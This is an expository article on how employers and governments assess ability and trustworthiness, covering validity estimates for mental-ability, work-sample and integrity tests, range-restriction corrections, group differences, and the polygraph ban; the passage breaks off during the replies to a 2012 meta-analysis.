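# Ability tests, integrity tests and security vetting: how institutions judge what people can do and whether they can be trusted

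## What a selector needs to know and how accuracy is measured

Personnel selection is how employers choose whom to hire. Security vetting is how governments, and companies that handle sensitive work, decide whom to trust with secrets, money or dangerous materials. Both require predicting how a person will behave over years from a few hours of tests and interviews and a file of records. Psychologists have studied hiring for about a century, mainly by testing applicants and later checking how they did in the job. Vetting has been studied less. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, describe personnel security as a discipline that runs largely on established custom, much of it with little empirical backing.

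Suppose a company that makes parts for military aircraft needs a database administrator. She will keep the databases running, restore them after a crash and decide which colleagues can read which tables. This requires an account with access to everything, including the engineering drawings, the payroll and the passwords for other systems. She could copy a table and, if the company has set things up badly, delete the log entry that recorded it. The company needs to know both whether she can do the work and whether she will act honestly when nobody is watching, because a skilled administrator could sell the drawings and an honest one could lose them in a botched backup.

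Martin and Mercer use a common model that splits trustworthiness into four parts: good intentions towards the organisation, integrity, competence, and consistency in doing what one says one will do. Skills tests assess competence, vetting assesses intentions and integrity, and consistency matters to both. They call the person vetting tries to keep out an "insider", someone who betrays trust by using legitimate access in ways that could cause harm. They add that most known insiders turned harmful only after joining, so even a perfect assessment of the administrator's character at her interview could not establish whether she would remain trustworthy.

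### Maximum and typical performance

Lee Cronbach, an American educational psychologist, supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem in his textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* (1949, revised 1960), which separated tests of maximum performance from measures of typical behaviour. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) explains that people taking a maximum-performance test are asked to solve problems as well as they can, and the questions almost always have right answers. Measures of typical behaviour cover what people would commonly do. Their questions rarely have right answers, though an employer may well prefer some replies to others.

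In 1988 the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction between maximum and typical performance, first made for tests, to work itself. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007) sets out their conditions for maximum performance: people know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to stay focused. These conditions are mostly absent on an ordinary working day. An administrator is barely aware of being observed, nobody has told her to try her hardest, and what counts is her average over months. She can choose whether to attend to a task, how much effort to give it and when to ease off. Performance on a short, evaluated task therefore depends mostly on ability, while everyday performance also depends on motivation. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli saw the two kinds of performance as ends of a continuum,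 with most real situations somewhere in between.

Klehe and Anderson tested the motivational part of this. Student volunteers spent 90 minutes in a laboratory looking up the prices of computer products on two retailers' websites, with the quick-search function blocked to make the work slow and tiresome. Eight of the 150 volunteers left early, and technical faults ruled out another four. Among the remaining 138, effort rose under maximum-performance conditions, while its link to results weakened and the link between ability and results grew stronger, as the theory predicts. Such a short laboratory task is only modest evidence about how people work years into a job.

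For the aircraft-parts company, honesty is a matter of typical performance. The company cares what the administrator does when she thinks nobody will check, and it can hardly recreate that situation in an assessment centre. A candidate who knows she is taking an honesty test is on her best behaviour, which is not what the company needs to measure.

Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, distinguish ability tests, which collect samples, from personality questionnaires, which collect signs. Someone who repairs a corrupted database in front of an examiner has shown that she can do it. A questionnaire records what people believe, or want others to believe, about their own habits. Those beliefs do follow behaviour to some extent. Kyllonen and Kell report correlations of .29 to .41 between people's descriptions of themselves and observers'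 descriptions of them, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

On a test of forty multiple-choice questions with four options each, a candidate who guesses every answer will get ten right on average, and her chance of getting twenty or more is below one in a thousand. If the forty questions are instead like "Have you ever taken money from an employer?", a thief who understands what the employer hopes to hear can give the desired answer every time. An honest person could give the same answers, so the answers alone do not separate the two. Faking is therefore a much bigger problem for questionnaires than for ability tests. In *Faking emotional intelligence (EI)* (Day and Carroll, 2008), the same people answered first as job applicants and then, two weeks later, as honestly as they could. Their scores on the self-report test shifted more than their scores on the ability test.

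A high score on an ability test does not prove ability, even if the test was supervised. People can score well without it if they have seen the questions beforehand or had a friend take an online test for them at home, which is the main reason for supervising tests and changing the questions. Luck can raise or lower a score, and Kyllonen and Kell also list fatigue, mood, lapses of attention and coaching among the things that affect scores. Test publishers therefore report a margin of error around each score.

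A low score doesn't show that someone lacks an ability if they underperformed on purpose. Job applicants rarely have a reason to do this, but people claiming disability benefits may. The Institute of Medicine describes short checks that psychologists mix into other tests to find out whether a person is really trying. Many test-takers also put in less than full effort, without meaning to deceive anyone, when the result has no consequences, and Kyllonen and Kell call it naive to assume otherwise.

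### The outcomes that stand in for good work and good conduct

To find out whether a selection method works, a researcher must compare its scores with a later outcome, which psychologists call the criterion. Good criteria are hard enough to find that the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) has a chapter on "the challenge of the criterion".

The usual criterion for ability is a supervisor's rating of the employee. Ratings are cheap and cover everybody, but they are crude. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, call them overly simplistic and point out that likability can raise both a candidate's interview score and her later rating, which makes the interview look more accurate than it is. The choice of criterion can considerably change how accurate a method appears. Hunter (1986) pooled a dozen studies that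 had objective measures of job performance and found that tests of general mental ability predicted those measures much better than they predicted supervisors' ratings.

A supervisor's rating is close to useless as a measure of honesty. The supervisor sees whether the administrator turns up and answers her email, so an administrator who steals files but is pleasant and punctual will get a good rating until someone notices that the files are missing.

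Personnel records, which list warnings, dismissals and unexplained absences, are the obvious alternative. Psychologists call the behaviour behind these entries, along with theft, sabotage and leaking, counterproductive work behaviour. Records of absence are fairly complete because absence is easy to notice, but records of theft include only thieves who were caught. An employer that searches harder will therefore record more theft among equally honest staff, and a method that predicts recorded theft may partly be predicting who is careless enough to get caught.

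Researchers can learn about undetected acts by asking people, usually anonymously, what they have done. Admissions reveal much that never enters a personnel file, but they depend on candour. This is a particular problem when the selection method is also a questionnaire, because candid people admit wrongdoing on both forms and liars deny it on both. The two sets of answers then agree even if neither is much help in identifying who steals.

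Espionage is the hardest outcome to observe because it is rare and spies hide it, sometimes with help from a foreign intelligence service. Nobody can count the spies who were never caught, and the known cases are too few for a study that tests thousands of new recruits and tracks which ones become spies. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as staged crimes or ordinary workplace misconduct. Anyone who applies the results to espionage must then argue that a method that works on the substitute would also work on spies.

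An accuracy figure therefore always describes how well a method predicts one particular thing. Hough and Oswald argue that a method's accuracy depends largely on how well what it measures matches what it has to predict. In one of their examples, tests of judgement in dealing with people predicted students' performance at medical schools centred on patient care, but not at those centred on basic science. They also report a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) that fits this argument less well, since it found that matching narrow mental abilities to the tasks of a job made little difference. For the aircraft-parts company, this means that a method known to predict supervisors' ratings well may never have been tested on whether it predicts theft of drawings.

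### Validity and what a correlation means

In professional usage, validity means how far evidence and theory support a particular use of a score. Here it has the narrower meaning usual in hiring research, which is the correlation between scores on a selection method and a later outcome. To calculate it, researchers convert every score and outcome into a distance from the average in standard deviations (the standard unit of spread), multiply each person's two figures together, and average the products. If people above average on the test also tend to be above average at work, most products are positive and so is the correlation. A useful method has a correlation between 0 and 1.

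A figure like .31 means little to most people, and statisticians have looked for a plainer way to put it. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, restate a correlation as the chance that someone is above average on the outcome, given that she is above average on the score. If scores and outcomes both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) jointly, that chance is

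1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

The formula has a short geometrical proof. The standardised outcome is y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·e, where x is the standardised test score and e is the part of the outcome that the score doesn't predict, independent of x and also normally distributed. On a plot with x running across and e running up, candidates are spread equally in every direction from the centre, so the share of them in any wedge is proportional to its angle. Candidates in the top half of scores lie to the right of the centre, in a wedge of 180 degrees. Those who also end up in the top half of outcomes lie above the line y = 0, which slopes down to the right from the centre at an angle of arcsin(r). They fill a wedge of 90 degrees plus arcsin(r), and dividing that by 180 degrees gives the formula.

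| Validity (r) | arcsin(r), in degrees | Chance that a top-half scorer has a top-half outcome |
|---|---|---|
| .51 | 30.7 | 67% |
| .31 | 18.1 | 60% |
| .22 | 12.7 | 57% |
| .11 | 6.3 | 54% |

An applicant picked at random has a 50% chance of turning out better than most. Successive reviews have put the validity of general mental ability tests at .51, then .31, then .22. On this reading, the dispute is about whether an applicant who scores in the top half has a 67% or a 57% chance of turning out better than most. The heights of fathers and sons correlate at .40 in Karl Pearson's data from 1896. *CL*, a teaching note by Wuensch (2015), converts this to a 63% chance that, if Joe is taller than Sam, Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. The same conversion works for two applicants, so at a validity of .31 the one with the higher score will turn out the better worker about six times in ten.

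The formula also illustrates the gap between what people can do and what they usually do. Kyllonen and Kell cite a meta-analytic correlation of .42 between typical and maximum performance at work. At that correlation, a person who is in the top half when trying her hardest has about a 64% chance of being in the top half on ordinary days.

These percentages describe everyone who scores above the middle, and an employer who can be more selective does better. At a validity of .31, a candidate two standard deviations above average on the test should perform, on average, 0.62 standard deviations above average at work, with about a 74% chance of being in the top half. Liu and colleagues show how to move the cut-off on the outcome as well. Their example is the US military's entrance test, which correlates at .767 with the ACT, a college admissions exam, a far stronger correlation than hiring methods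 achieve. Someone who scores above 22 on the ACT, slightly better than the national average, has an 83% chance of beating the median on the military test but only a 43% chance of reaching its top fifth.

Published validities are usually larger than the correlations researchers observed, because researchers correct for two effects, which the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology describes in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*. First, supervisors' ratings are noisy, which hides part of any real relation. Second, employers rate only the people they hired, who tend to have similar scores, and it is hard to see a relation among people who barely differ (psychologists call this range restriction). Correcting for these effects is legitimate in principle, but psychologists disagree about how much to correct, and that choice can affect the result as much as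 the data do. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) corrects an observed correlation of .16 to .22.

Dividing people into top and bottom halves makes sense for job performance, which varies by degree, but makes little sense for spying, which a person either does or doesn't do. Yes-or-no outcomes like this need different terms. The base rate is the share of a tested group that has the trait the tester is looking for, such as being a spy. Sensitivity is the share of guilty people whom a test flags. A false positive is an innocent person whom a test flags. When offenders are rare, false positives can easily outnumber offenders.

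## Testing ability

The aircraft-parts company can start with the easier half of its problem, finding out whether a candidate can run its databases. The cheapest way is a general mental ability test, a set of short problems in reasoning, vocabulary and arithmetic. People who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the others, and psychologists treat what the scores have in common as a single general ability. A company can buy such a test from a publisher, give it to hundreds of applicants and have a computer mark it. The test takes about an hour and requires no experience of the job.

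A job knowledge test covers what the candidate has already learned, such as which backups she would need to restore a table to its state at noon yesterday. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but somebody who knows the work has to write the questions and keep them up to date. In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the job. The company might give her a damaged copy of a database and have a senior administrator watch her repair it, ticking off each step on a checklist. That could take both of them half a day.

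Job knowledge tests and work samples do not suit a bright beginner whom the company plans to train, but they have an advantage for candidates. As Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, people can get better at them through study and practice, so an employer can tell a rejected applicant what to work on. An employer can offer much less advice to someone who did badly on a reasoning test.

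Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 19 hiring methods and used a formula for what a method is worth. Compared with picking applicants at random, the yearly gain for each person hired is

gain = r × SD × z

where r is the validity, SD is the standard deviation of yearly output in money, and z is the average test score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant. Schmidt and Hunter put SD at no less than 40% of salary. Suppose the administrator's job pays $100,000 and the company hires from the top half of scorers, which makes z about 0.8. A test with a validity of .51 is then worth about $16,300 a year per hire. At .31 it is worth about $9,900, and at .22 about $7,000. All three sums are far more than the price of a test, so the dispute over validity bears less on whether to test than on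 which methods deserve the most weight. The formula also covers output alone. It leaves out what the company would lose if the administrator sold the drawings.

### How .51 became .31

Most studies of hiring tests are small, usually with 40 to 70 employees according to Schmidt and Hunter. In a study of 50 people, a test whose true correlation with performance is .25 can easily show a correlation anywhere from zero to .5. For decades psychologists took this variation to mean that a test could work in one firm and fail in a similar one. In the late 1970s Schmidt and Hunter found that chance explained most of the variation, and researchers began to pool the studies.

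That effort produced the figure of .51. Around 1980 Hunter pooled 515 studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test developed by the US Employment Service. In jobs of medium complexity, which make up more than 60% of American jobs, the average observed correlation between general ability and performance was .28. Hunter first corrected for noise in supervisors' ratings, putting the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker at .60. Dividing .28 by the square root of .60 gives .36. Correcting for range restriction then raised the figure to .51.

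The standard formula for that correction is

r' = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the applicants' spread of scores divided by the employees' spread. To see where it comes from, measure scores and performance in units of the employees' own standard deviations. Among employees, test scores account for r² of the variance in performance and leave 1 − r² unexplained. Applicants' scores are spread U times as widely, so the same relation between score and performance now accounts for r²U², while the unexplained part stays the same size. The total variance is therefore 1 + r²(U² − 1), and dividing rU by its square root gives the correlation among applicants. This works if the relation follows a straight line and performance would have scattered around that line just as much among the people the employer turned down.

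The size of the correction then depends on U. If the observed correlation is .25 and the employees' spread is 0.67 of the applicants', U is 1.49 and the corrected correlation is .36. If the employees' spread is 0.9 of the applicants', U is 1.11 and the corrected correlation is .28.

Hunter put the spread of test scores among employees at 0.67 of the spread among applicants. He had no scores for applicants, so he used the spread among employees pooled from all the jobs in the collection. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) accepted the correction for noisy ratings but found no reasonable basis for the 0.67. In most of these studies, researchers had tested people who already had the job. In the others, applicants took the test but employers never saw the scores. Since no employer had used the test to hire, hiring could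 narrow the spread of scores only indirectly, through whatever method the employer did use.

Hiring on something other than the test usually narrows the spread of test scores only slightly. Suppose an employer hires the better half of its applicants by interview. If it had hired the better half by test score, the spread of test scores among its employees would be 0.60 of the applicants' spread, which removes 64% of the variance. But interview and test scores correlate at .5 at most, so they share at most a quarter of their variance, and the spread falls only to √(1 − 0.25 × 0.64), or 0.92. Correcting for this raises an observed correlation of .25 to .27. To bring the spread down to 0.67, the employer would need a hiring method that correlated about .8 with the test, and it would have to turn away 19 of every 20 applicants. In a later batch of 264 studies that the Employment Service ran the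 same way, the employees' spread was 0.94 of the applicants'.

Other reviewers had made a similar mistake by taking U from the few studies that had tested applicants and applying it to all the rest. A review of European studies had values of U for only 20 of its 120 studies, with an average of 1.61, though 78% of the studies had tested current employees. More than half of those values were estimated from hiring rates, on the assumption that employers had picked people on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked that assumption against admissions at 174 American colleges. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54 for scores on the SAT entrance exam if they had chosen on those scores alone, but the actual average was 1.2.

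Sackett and colleagues concluded that a meta-analyst without a sound value for U should not correct for range restriction, accepting a small underestimate to avoid a large overestimate. They combined four sets of studies on general mental ability in this way.

| Studies | Number of studies | People | Observed correlation | Corrected for noisy ratings | Older figure, corrected for range restriction too |
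|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Employment Service, earlier | 515 | 38,620 | .25 | .32 | .51 (medium-complexity jobs only) |
| US Employment Service, later | 264 | 38,251 | .21 | .27 | none |
| Europe | 93 | 9,554 | .29 | .40 | .62 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 2,469 | .22 | .28 | .48 |

The corrected figures average .31 when weighted by the number of people. Structured interviews, which had tied with ability tests at .51 in 1998, ranked highest at .42.

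### The reply, and newer data

Oh, Le and Roth answered that range restriction can matter in studies of current employees too. Other critics note that employers have long valued mental ability in hiring, so it seems odd to assume that the range of their employees' scores was hardly narrowed. Employers can favour quick thinkers without using a published test. Leaving out the correction treats the effect of range restriction as zero, which is surely a slight underestimate.

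Sackett and colleagues replied in 2023 that they had never denied the possibility, but they calculated that the effect becomes large only when an employer's hiring method correlates above .70 with the test and the employer hires no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study in these collections came from such an employer. In 2021 they had calculated that the most restriction they considered plausible would raise .31 to .34. If supervisors agree with one another less than Sackett and colleagues assumed, at .52 instead of .60, the figure reaches .36. The critics therefore have a fair case for something above .31. A return to .51 would require most employers to have hired almost the same people they would have chosen by test score, and the 0.94 from the later American studies makes that hard to believe.

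The objection about job complexity matters more for the aircraft-parts company. Schmidt and Hunter reported validities of .58 for professional and managerial jobs, .56 for complex technical jobs, .40 for semi-skilled jobs and .23 for unskilled ones. An average of .31 over all jobs does not show this rise with complexity. The disputed correction probably inflates all of these figures, but it is less clear how it could have produced the rise. Running databases is complex technical work, so an ability test may well be more useful for hiring an administrator than the overall average suggests.

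Nearly all of this evidence is old, since the studies behind .51 date from before the mid-1970s. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. It reports an observed correlation of .16. Corrections for noisy ratings and, in the studies that had tested applicants, for range restriction raise this to .22. The fall from .51 to .31 came mostly from undoing a correction, while the further fall to .22 came from raw correlations that are lower than in the older studies.

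An early version of that analysis suggests that changes in work may be the reason. Factory jobs dominated the older data, and supervisors there mostly judged how much a worker produced and how well. Many employers now also expect teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on reasoning. Nobody has shown that this is the reason, and the newer studies may differ from the older ones in other ways. Validity also varies between settings. The 2023 analysis puts the standard deviation of true validities at .11, so validity should fall between .08 and .36 in about four in five settings.

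The same revision lowered the validity estimate for work samples from .54 to .33, largely because of a newer collection of 54 studies. The estimate for job knowledge tests fell from .48 to .40. Job knowledge tests now rank above general ability tests, but their estimate comes from fewer than 4,000 people.

Ability tests still have some clear uses, even with the lower figures. According to Sackett and colleagues, general ability has long been the best predictor of how much people learn in training, though nobody has yet rechecked those validities for the same overcorrection. If the company plans to give a beginner a year of expensive training, a reasoning test is still a sensible place to start.

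### Skill and discipline in the US Army

Supervisors' ratings mix several things, and the US Army set out to separate them. It began planning Project A in 1980 to improve how it chose recruits and assigned them to jobs. *Improving the Selection, Classification, and Utilization of Army Enlisted Personnel* (U.S. Army Research Institute, 1992) describes the design. The researchers chose 19 occupations to represent more than 250 entry-level ones, and in the summer and autumn of 1985 they tested soldiers already serving in them. They had the Army's existing aptitude scores, new tests of spatial and perceptual ability, and questionnaires about temperament, interests and background.

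They measured the outcomes just as carefully. In the occupations they studied most closely, each soldier performed 15 tasks from the job, such as repairing a radio, while a trained observer checked off every step. Each soldier also took a written test of 150 to 200 questions on 30 tasks. About two supervisors and three fellow soldiers rated each person, and the researchers collected records of awards, fitness, promotion and punishment.

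*Project A Validity Results* (McHenry, Hough and colleagues, 1990) related 24 scores from the tests and questionnaires to five components of performance in nine of the jobs. The ability tests were the best predictors of technical proficiency, both in a soldier's own occupation and in the general tasks every soldier must know. The temperament questionnaires were better predictors of effort and leadership, and of personal discipline.

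In the Army's own tables, skill and conduct were only weakly related. Among medics, scores on the hands-on technical tasks correlated −.10 with the number of punishments a soldier had received under Article 15, the rule that lets commanders punish minor offences without a court-martial. Among radio operators the correlation was −.09. Skilled soldiers were punished slightly less often, but an officer could have predicted almost nothing about a medic's discipline from skill alone. Overall ratings from supervisors and peers also correlated only weakly with hands-on skill, at .17 for medics and .20 for radio operators, so ratings alone would not have captured most of the differences in skill that the observers recorded.

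Researchers can measure range restriction more directly in Project A than in most hiring research, where they have to guess at it, because the Army selects on an ability test and keeps the scores of the people who take it. The temperament results need more caution, because the soldiers in 1985 were already in the Army and had less reason than job applicants to fake their answers.

### Differences between groups

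Black and White Americans differ in their average scores on many hiring tests, and the gap is largest on tests of general ability. Researchers express the gap as d, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The table below gives the values of d that Sackett and colleagues collected alongside the validities. The last column shows what share of Black applicants would pass if the company set a pass mark that half of White applicants reach, assuming scores in both groups follow the bell curve with the same spread.

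| Method | Validity in 1998 | Revised validity | Black–White difference (d) | Black applicants who pass when 50% of White applicants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability test | .51 | .31 | 0.79 | 21% |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 0.54 | 29% |

These values are rough. The value for job knowledge tests comes from people already in work, so it may understate the gap among applicants. The gap alone doesn't show that a test is unfair, meaning that it predicts worse performance from Black applicants than they go on to achieve. To check this, researchers have to compare predicted with actual performance in each group. Whatever the reason for the gap, an employer that relies mainly on an ability test will hire few Black applicants, which psychologists call adverse impact.

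For decades employers believed they could reduce this effect only by hiring less capable people, because the test with the largest gap was also thought to be the best predictor. Some employers gave the ability test the same weight as everything else, which lost some accuracy. Others set a very low pass mark on it and lost most of the information it provided.

Under the revised validities, employers lose much less accuracy by leaving out an ability test. In 2023 Sackett and colleagues combined six methods into a single score: an ability test, a structured interview, an integrity test, a conscientiousness questionnaire, a scored life-history form and a test of judgement in work situations. With the older validities, the ability test deserved the most weight, and dropping it cut the combined validity from .66 to .46. With the revised ones, it ranked fourth, and dropping it cut the combined validity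 only from .61 to .56. Across all the smaller combinations of these methods, those without an ability test were on average about as accurate as those of the same size with one. An employer can therefore usually find a combination that predicts about as well and has smaller group differences.

That result rests on the revised validities, so if the critics are right that .31 is too low, dropping the ability test lowers validity by more than .05. It is also an average for overall job performance, and a company that needs fast learners or has unusually complex work would lose more. Structured interviews also take an interviewer's time for every candidate, which a company with 2,000 applicants may be unable to spare until it has narrowed the field with a quicker method.

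### Tests that candidates take at home

That cheaper method is often an online ability test that applicants take at home. Cheating on one used to require a clever and willing friend, but now a chatbot can help at any hour for almost nothing. The tests use short reasoning and knowledge questions with one right answer, which chatbots handle well.

The published validities of .31 and .22 are little help in judging how much cheating damages a test. About four in five of the studies behind them tested current employees, who had little reason to cheat because their jobs did not depend on the score, so the figures describe tests that people took honestly.

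Suppose that 20 of the company's 100 applicants use a chatbot, that all 20 score two standard deviations above the average of the others, and that they would do the job no better or worse than anyone else. The test's validity falls from .31 to about .21, but the damage to the shortlist is greater. Only about two of the 80 honest applicants will score higher than the cheats, so if the company interviews the top 20, about 18 of them will be people whose scores don't measure their ability. A modest amount of cheating does most harm at the top of the ranking, which is the part an employer uses. The company could limit the harm by using the home test only to drop the lowest scorers, but it would then have more applicants left to assess.

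The company could also give the people on its shortlist a second, supervised test. A lower score the second time is weak evidence of cheating, because anyone who did very well the first time probably had some luck. If the test has a reliability of .80, meaning that two honest attempts would correlate at .80, people who scored two standard deviations above average at home will average 1.6 under supervision even if none of them cheated. The company would do better to rank people on the supervised score alone.

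A supervised work sample is the safest choice for testing a database administrator. The company has to decide whether she may use an AI assistant while she repairs the database. If she will have one at work, allowing it makes the test more like the job and shows whether she notices when the assistant proposes a command that would delete the wrong table. The revised validity of .33 for work samples comes from a collection published in 2005, before such assistants existed, so the company would need to check how well a test with an assistant predicts job performance.

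## Testing honesty with questionnaires

A supervised work sample will show the aircraft-parts company whether its candidate can repair a database, but very little about whether she would sell the drawings. The cheapest tool on the market for judging that risk is an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to predict dishonest or harmful behaviour at work. Overt integrity tests contain direct questions about theft and other wrongdoing. Personality-based tests contain questions about habits and temperament, so a candidate may not realise that her honesty is being tested.

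*Validity of Integrity Tests for Predicting Drug and Alcohol Abuse* (Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones) traces personality-based integrity tests to 1948, when Harrison Gough adapted a delinquency scale into a questionnaire for employers. Overt integrity tests followed in 1951 with the Reid Report, a collection of questions that had seemed to separate honest from dishonest people during polygraph examinations.

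### How publishers build and score the tests

The items below are invented, but they resemble the ones that publishers use.

| Invented item | Kind of test | Answer that counts against the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Most people who handle cash pocket some of it sooner or later. | Overt | Agree |
| A worker who takes home a $10 tool should keep her job. | Overt | Agree |
| What is the total value of the goods you have taken from employers? | Overt | A large sum |
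| I would rather try something risky than follow a routine. | Personality-based | Agree |
| I had a lot of arguments with my teachers. | Personality-based | Agree |
| I check my work before I hand it in. | Personality-based | Disagree |

The first two items are based on the idea that people who steal tend to think theft is common and forgivable. The third asks for a confession. The last three are meant to detect impulsiveness, trouble with authority and carelessness, which may go along with many kinds of misconduct.

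*The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised the US Congress, describes two ways publishers can choose test questions. They can start from a theory of what makes people dishonest and write questions to measure those causes, or they can try out a long list of questions and keep those whose answers are associated with later misconduct, whatever the questions are about. Some tests ask, for example, how often applicants blush or make their beds.

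To score a test, the publisher or employer adds up points for the answers and compares the total with a cut-off. The employer often receives only a category, such as a risk level or a recommendation to hire, although a psychologist would prefer the score and its margin of error. Depending on the test and the cut-off, 30 to 60% of people fail, so an employer needs many more applicants than jobs. Publishers keep their scoring keys secret, which protects their product but also means that outsiders have rarely been able to check it.

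### The polygraph ban

For years these questionnaires competed with the polygraph, a machine that records bodily signs such as pulse and breathing while an examiner asks questions. FindLaw, a legal information site, cites an estimate of four million polygraph tests a year in the United States, 70 to 80% of them for hiring. The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which Congress passed that June, ended most of this testing. *Prohibitions on lie detector use* (2023), a section of the U.S. Code, bars private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting that an applicant take a lie detector test, and from using the results of an earlier one. The chapter that contains it, *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, exempts governments and makes narrower exceptions for national defence, security firms and the handling of drugs. Federal agencies could therefore keep using polygraphs, but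 the aircraft-parts company could not ordinarily give its administrator such a test.

The ban covers machines but not written questionnaires, so employers turned to those. According to FindLaw, by 1990 about 6,000 organisations were giving as many as five million integrity tests a year. Employers also hoped that a test would help defend them if they were sued for hiring a dangerous employee, though the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no published case in which an employer had relied on one. A few states set their own limits. Rhode Island, for example, allows integrity tests but not as the primary basis for an employer's decision.

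Most of the research on these tests comes from retailing, and most of the people who took them were applying to be shop assistants or for similar jobs. Anyone who applies the results to a database administrator at a defence supplier is assuming that dishonesty looks much the same in both places.

### What Congress's advisers concluded in 1990

After most employers stopped using the polygraph in hiring, a House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the questionnaires worked. The agency concluded that the research did not clearly support or dismiss the claim that they predict dishonest behaviour. Almost all the studies came from people who worked for the tests' publishers, and independent researchers had not repeated them.

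Many studies also had weak designs. Some checked integrity tests against polygraph results, though nobody had shown that the polygraph was good enough for hiring. Another treated differences in how much Salvation Army bell-ringers collected as evidence of theft, though some of the volunteers may have stood where passers-by gave more. In a third, a company's losses fell most in the two months after it started using an integrity test, too soon for more than a few of its staff to have been hired using the test.

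The agency found five studies that came close to what an employer needs. In each, a retailer tested people, hired them whatever their scores, and later recorded who was caught stealing or doing something similarly dishonest. The largest study had these results.

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught | 75 | 16 | 91 |
| Not caught | 2,145 | 1,554 | 3,699 |
| Total | 2,220 | 1,570 | 3,790 |

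The test flagged 75 of the 91 people caught, a sensitivity of 82%. If the company had hired only those who passed, 1.0% of its hires would have been caught instead of 2.4%. But it would have turned away 59% of its applicants, and for each of those who was caught, about 29 never were. In the five studies, between 73% and 97% of those who failed the test were never caught.

A correlation describes this result poorly. The figures in the table give a correlation of only .08, and it would have been .13 even if all 91 people who were caught had failed, because so few were caught and so many failed the test. Correlations between test results and recorded theft are therefore low partly because theft is so rarely recorded.

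The publishers' main defence was that many of the 2,145 may have been thieves who got away with it. That could well be true. In a survey of more than 9,000 employees funded by the National Institute of Justice, 35% of retail employees admitted some kind of theft and 7% admitted taking goods. Most of the 35% had only misused the staff discount. If 35% of the 3,790 stole something, and uncaught thieves failed the test as often as caught ones, about half of the people who failed were thieves. If only the 7% who take goods count, the share is about 9%. Both estimates depend on the assumption about uncaught thieves, which may be wrong because people who are good at avoiding detection may also be good at passing the test.

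The agency also worried about honest people who fail. If one interviewer misjudges a candidate, the next may judge her differently, but a questionnaire with consistent scores will give her the same wrong result each time she takes it. If employers all use similar tests, she could be turned away repeatedly. She also can't study to improve her score, as she could for an arithmetic test. A former thief who now tells the truth about her past may even score worse than she did when she lied about it.

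People in the testing industry reacted angrily. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, called the report misleading and said leading experts had judged it scientifically flawed. Schmidt and colleagues, who were academics, complained that the agency had relied on a few chosen studies and ignored most of the literature. They preferred a 1991 report for the American Psychological Association, which was generally favourable to the tests. Their complaint about coverage was reasonable, and the obvious remedy was to pool all the studies.

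### Two meta-analyses

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992), in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, pooled the results of studies of integrity tests for a US defence research centre concerned with personnel security, and published the work in a journal the next year. They wrote to the publishers of all 43 tests they knew to be in use, and accepted unpublished reports and even computer printouts. This gave them 665 correlations, with sample sizes totalling more than 576,000.

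Their best-known result is a validity of .41 for predicting supervisors' ratings, from studies in which people took the test first and researchers collected the ratings later. Across all studies of job performance, the validity was .34, with almost no difference between overt tests (.33) and personality-based ones (.35). For counterproductive work behaviour it was .47.

The .47 is an average of very different results. The standard deviation was .37, and chance and the other statistical effects that Ones and colleagues could allow for explained only 9% of the variation between studies. The outcomes included dismissals, absences and confessions on another questionnaire, so the average gives little information about how well the tests predict any one of them. The researchers concluded that the tests predict disruptive behaviour in general better than they predict theft alone.

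Two decades later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules. It included only the 104 studies that met professional standards and related an integrity scale to the behaviour of individual workers. The validity for job performance was .15 overall, .27 in studies by test publishers and .12 in all other studies.

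The overall figure for misconduct was .32, but it depended heavily on how researchers had learned of the misconduct. The last column of the table below uses the earlier conversion formula.

| How researchers measured misconduct | Validity | Chance that a top-half scorer is in the better half for conduct |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own report | .42 | 64% |
| Employee records | .15 | 55% |
| Reports by other people | .11 | 54% |

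If the first row is correct, the test is fairly useful, roughly as good as the best methods for predicting job performance, but if either of the other two is correct, an employer learns almost nothing from it about an individual candidate.

### The replies

The journal printed two replies alongside the new analysis. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well*, objected that the analysis covered only part of the available evidence and included scales that were not integrity tests. They also disputed its handling of range restriction. They argued that the gap between publishers' results and others' did not prove bias, because other explanations were likely. Publishers and outsiders may use different tests or measure performance differently.

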